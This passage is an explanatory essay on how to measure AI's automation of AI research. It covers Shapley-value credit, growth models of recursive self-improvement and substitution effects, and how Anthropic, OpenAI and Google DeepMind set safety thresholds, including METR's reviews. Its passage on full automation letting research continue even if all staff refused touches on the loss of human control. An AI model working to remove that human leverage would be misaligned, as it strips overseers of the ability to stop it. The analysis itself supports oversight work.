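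The paper recommends using the metrics together because no single one is enough. It describes headcount, the distribution of computing power and the capital share as relatively easy to track, and randomised comparisons as much more work. The easily tracked metrics are the least informative about what people add. A company that reported a falling headcount, less time spent on experiments and a rising capital share would probably depend less on its researchers than before, but nobody could calculate its removal loss from these figures.

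Some of the metrics are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests sharing them only with selected auditors or officials. METR had similar access to data in its work at Anthropic. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust METR's judgement.

### Dividing the credit

METR's estimate that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI raises another problem, because there is no obvious way to divide credit between causes that reinforce each other. Suppose AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast and better management makes it 1.25 times as fast. Together they double it, from 100 points to 200. If AI came first, it added 60 points and management added 40. If management came first, it added 25 and AI added 75. AI's share is therefore 60% or 75%, depending on the order.

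The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, which is to average over all possible orders. Each cause's average is now called its *Shapley value*, and here AI's is 67.5 points. For people and AI working together, there are only two orders, so if nothing happens without either of them:

credit to people = ½ × [F(H, 0) + F(H, A) − F(0, A)]

The first term is what people would achieve alone, and the other two together are what they add to a company that already has its AI. The rest of the credit goes to AI, so the two shares always add up to the whole, whereas the losses from removing people and from removing AI may not.

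The table applies the formula to three companies, the first two of which are the ones from the discussion of parity.

| People alone | AI alone | Together | Credit to people | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 100 | 45% | 70% |
| 70 | 80 | 100 | 45% | 20% |
| 20 | 100 | 95 | 8% | −5% |

People get 45% of the credit in both of the first two companies, but without them the first would lose 70% of its progress and the second only 20%. In the third, they get 8% even though the company would progress faster without them, because the formula also counts what they could have done without AI.

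## Is there a sharp threshold at all?

AI progress could start to accelerate long before AI does all of AI research, and it might not accelerate even then. Many people since I. J. Good have expected something dramatic to happen once AI can do all of this research, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that some still treat full automation as enough to make progress accelerate.

### A model with no jump at 100%

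Imagine a company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed number of chips. Let S be the level of its AI software, measured by how much research its AI systems can do on a given chip. Better software helps the company make further improvements, because its AI gets more done. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the easiest ideas tend to go first. A simple model of these two effects is

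growth rate of S = c × S^(f × λ − β)

where c is a constant and f is the automated share of research input. Lambda (λ) measures the returns to research effort, and beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If S rises by 1%, the extra AI work raises the growth rate by about f × λ per cent, while the harder ideas lower it by about β per cent. Growth therefore accelerates when

f > β / λ

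Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so λ/β is 1.5. Growth then starts to accelerate when AI does about 67% of the work. The table shows how long the software takes to double if the automated share stays fixed and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Automated share | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.0 months | 272 months |
| 50% | 13.1 months | 26.2 months |
| 67% | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
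| 80% | 11.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 90% | 10.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 99% | 10.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 100% | 10.1 months | 2.5 months |

Going from 99% to 100% shortens the tenth doubling by about four days. Even around 67%, where growth starts to accelerate, nobody would notice a break, since the tenth doubling takes 13 months at 65% and a little over 11 at 68%.

The company's dependence on people does change abruptly when AI reaches 100% of the work. In this model, human and AI work are multiplied together, so removing people stops research entirely when AI does 99% of the work but has no effect when AI does all of it. Automating the last 1% would hardly make the company faster, but it would let research continue even if all the company's researchers refused to work.

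### How quickly do ideas get harder?

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses r for the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. In the growth model, r equals λ/β. If r is above one, doubling the input more than doubles the output, so each doubling comes faster than the last when output feeds back into research. Forethought illustrates this with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people meant more ideas for producing food.

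Since r is λ/β, progress starts to accelerate when the automated share reaches 1/r. Most of the estimates in the table below come from Forethought's note. The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill, as cited in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Field | Estimate of r | Share at which progress would accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Never |
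| Linear programming | 1.1 | 91% |
| AI software overall | 1.2 | 83% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 71% |
| Language models | 1.9 | 53% |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 29% |

The threshold would be at 100% only if r were exactly one. If r were below one, progress would still slow down even after AI took over all the research, unless the company kept adding chips.

The evidence doesn't show which of these cases applies to AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2 for AI software overall, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 reasonable. Across these ranges, acceleration could begin when AI does less than a third of the work, or it could never begin. The estimates are also based on what human researchers achieved in the past, and additional AI labour might have different returns.

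Forethought puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. This rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots also build them. These estimates exclude regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought also expects r to fall below one eventually, as the technology approaches physical limits, so any acceleration would be one part of an S-shaped curve.

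### When the last task matters

The growth model assumes that extra AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. If it can't, the last task matters much more. Economists often measure how well one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − θ), where θ is Benjamin Jones's parameter. σ is zero when no task can make up for another and 0.5 in Jones's main examples.

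Suppose a company's AI systems can supply 10,000 times as much research labour as its staff, but people still have to do 1% of the tasks and spend all their time on them. The table uses Tadepalli's equations to compare the company's research effort before and after AI learns to do that last 1%. An effort of 1 is what the staff could do without AI.

| σ | Effort with 1% left for people | Effort with nothing left | Increase |
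|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 0.2 | 316 | 10,000 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 10,000 | 2-fold |
| 0.61 | 7,780 | 10,000 | 1.3-fold |

When σ is zero, there is a sharp threshold at 100%, because until then the work left to people holds back the company's AI. When σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for his main results, the final step brings a smaller gain than many ordinary improvements. The jump also requires a lot of spare AI labour. If AI could supply only 50 times as much labour as the staff, automating the last 1% would make no difference even with σ at zero, because the staff could already do that 1% as fast as AI did the rest.

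Tadepalli reports that estimates of how well computing power can replace research labour range from not at all to easily, and his simulations allow any value from 0 to 0.83.

Even if σ is zero, progress can accelerate before AI automates the last task. In the table's first row, people keep 1% of the tasks, which limits research effort to 100. If they kept only 0.1%, the limit would be 1,000. Progress can therefore accelerate as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, it accelerates even though AI never automates 100% of the tasks. He estimates that each doubling of total research input cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5. With σ at zero, this would raise the limit about 2.5-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough to sustain acceleration.

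Raising the limit isn't enough, because the company also needs more AI labour from the same chips. On Tadepalli's main estimate, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only just above the doubling needed. He ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of them. He warns that 49% isn't the probability that this will happen.

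In these simulations, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while σ accounts for only 2%. So σ may greatly affect how abrupt the final step would be but have much less effect on whether progress accelerates.

The weakest part of the calculation is how it measures the human share. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. On that assumption, five-minute decisions about whether to abandon a project would have passed to AI years ago, but people still make them. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, either of which could slow progress.

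Automating the last task matters even less in a model that includes the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The outcome in the model depends on whether the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

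### Can the loop sustain itself yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, gaining one more point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research. This feedback loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

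The actual gain appears to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive with AI, and 16 successive gains of 9% make about a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, in which case the gain per point is below 9%.

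But this is an average over more than a year, and recent gains may be larger. Suppose that the first eight points each raised productivity by 2%. To reach a fourfold gain overall, the last eight would each have to raise it by almost 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

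They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so a company's benchmark scores could accelerate while its models got better at other work no faster than before.

Looking at one company may not be enough to detect a threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which companies that share improvements can together pass the point where progress feeds on itself, even if none would pass it alone. That point also need not occur at any particular level of AI capability, so capability tests alone could not locate it.

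### Four forecasts from one workshop

The experts at the Georgetown workshop in July 2025 disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different views of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four of these views.

| Picture | How far automation goes | What happens to progress |
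|---|---|---|
| Explosion | All the way, as faster research removes each obstacle | It becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast |
| Fizzle | Further and further | It levels off early, because each gain costs too much |
| Amdahl's law | Not all the way, because some tasks stay with people | It continues at a manageable pace |
| Expanding pie | Not all the way, because people keep finding new work | It may be very fast |

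Automating the last task doesn't have to set off the acceleration in any of these scenarios. In the explosion, research is already many times faster while people still do some of it. In a fizzle, progress might level off even if AI takes over the last task.

New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expected slow progress can say these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, and that the rest will be much harder.

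Toner and colleagues also warn that there may be little evidence about the most advanced tasks, such as setting a research strategy, until shortly before AI can do all of them. If there is a sharp threshold, companies might get very little warning.

### Vague words and gradual changes

Whether a term is precise is a separate question from whether the change it describes is sudden. "Cold" is a vague word, but water freezes at a definite temperature. Many countries define adulthood precisely in law, but nobody changes abruptly on their eighteenth birthday. Similarly, if a company's removal loss fell from 26% to 24%, it would pass Cotra's 25% line, but its staff might not notice any difference.

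People can disagree widely about when "recursive self-improvement" begins just because they define the term differently. Two members of Cunningham's group explain in a July research note for METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from better AI to AI research, while others require growth that keeps accelerating, or improvement without any people. In the growth model with r at 1.5, recursive self-improvement begins as soon as AI does any useful research under the loosest definition, when AI does 67% of the work under the definition that requires acceleration, and when AI does 100% under the definition that requires no people. People using any of these definitions could still agree about how fast the company was progressing.

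When they need to be precise, the two economists avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is, which can change gradually. Researchers would have to measure substitution and returns to learn whether the change will be abrupt, because a better definition can only settle what people mean by full automation.

### Where companies draw the line

A company's safety rules need a threshold even if the change is gradual, just as a road needs a speed limit even though nothing special happens at 50 miles an hour. The threshold can be based on whether AI could replace the staff or on how fast AI is improving, and a company could reach either one without the other. AI could replace researchers without speeding up progress if it did their work at the same pace and cost. If AI made progress eight times as fast but still needed 50 people to choose the projects, the company would not have reached the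 replacement threshold, even though the pace would have become a concern long before.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses both tests, and meeting either is enough. One asks whether the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

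- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect.
- The new rate is also double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress.

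Anthropic's older rules put more weight on replacing people. In March 2025, the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. The current version has no separate threshold for entry-level work, so AI could take over all of that work without triggering the rule, as long as progress didn't double.

The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also used both kinds of test, though either company may have changed its wording since. OpenAI's top level for self-improvement covered either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The level below it, "High", compared AI's help to giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant, which tests neither replacement nor the speed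 of progress. Google DeepMind had one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, and another for AI that could do, at a similar cost, all the work of any of its teams improving AI.

### METR's objection in May

A company that watches only for full automation can miss a large acceleration before it. METR raised this objection in May 2026, in its review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that acceleration before full automation could contribute to the same danger.

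METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. But it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In a second review, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence but repeated its criticism about acceleration. That criticism applies whether or not Opus 4.6 was dangerous. In the growth model with r at 1.5, progress starts to accelerate while people still do a third of the work, so showing that AI can't yet replace the staff does little to show that the pace is safe.

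### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

By November the dispute was about speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that Anthropic had just said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. After reading METR's assessment, which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

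Her reading is reasonable, but the figures are too uncertain to confirm it. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is rough, and the true figure could easily be above or below two. The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI. If that progress had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

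Other parts of the policy make the line easier to cross. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, so a company at 1.9 times and still accelerating could qualify. Automation also only has to be a plausible cause, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It is harder to judge whether progress is likely to accelerate further. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic within 12 months, according to the extracts published by Mowshowitz, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

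In its review of the August risk report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold.

In his statement on METR's assessment, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He didn't say whether the company had crossed the threshold, but he promised an analysis that would include where it stands against its policy.

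For models beyond the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete records of all critical AI development, and risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends stricter protections for the whole industry but doesn't commit to adopting them alone. With a single threshold at twofold acceleration, much of this depends on whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, which nobody can currently measure. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same protections.
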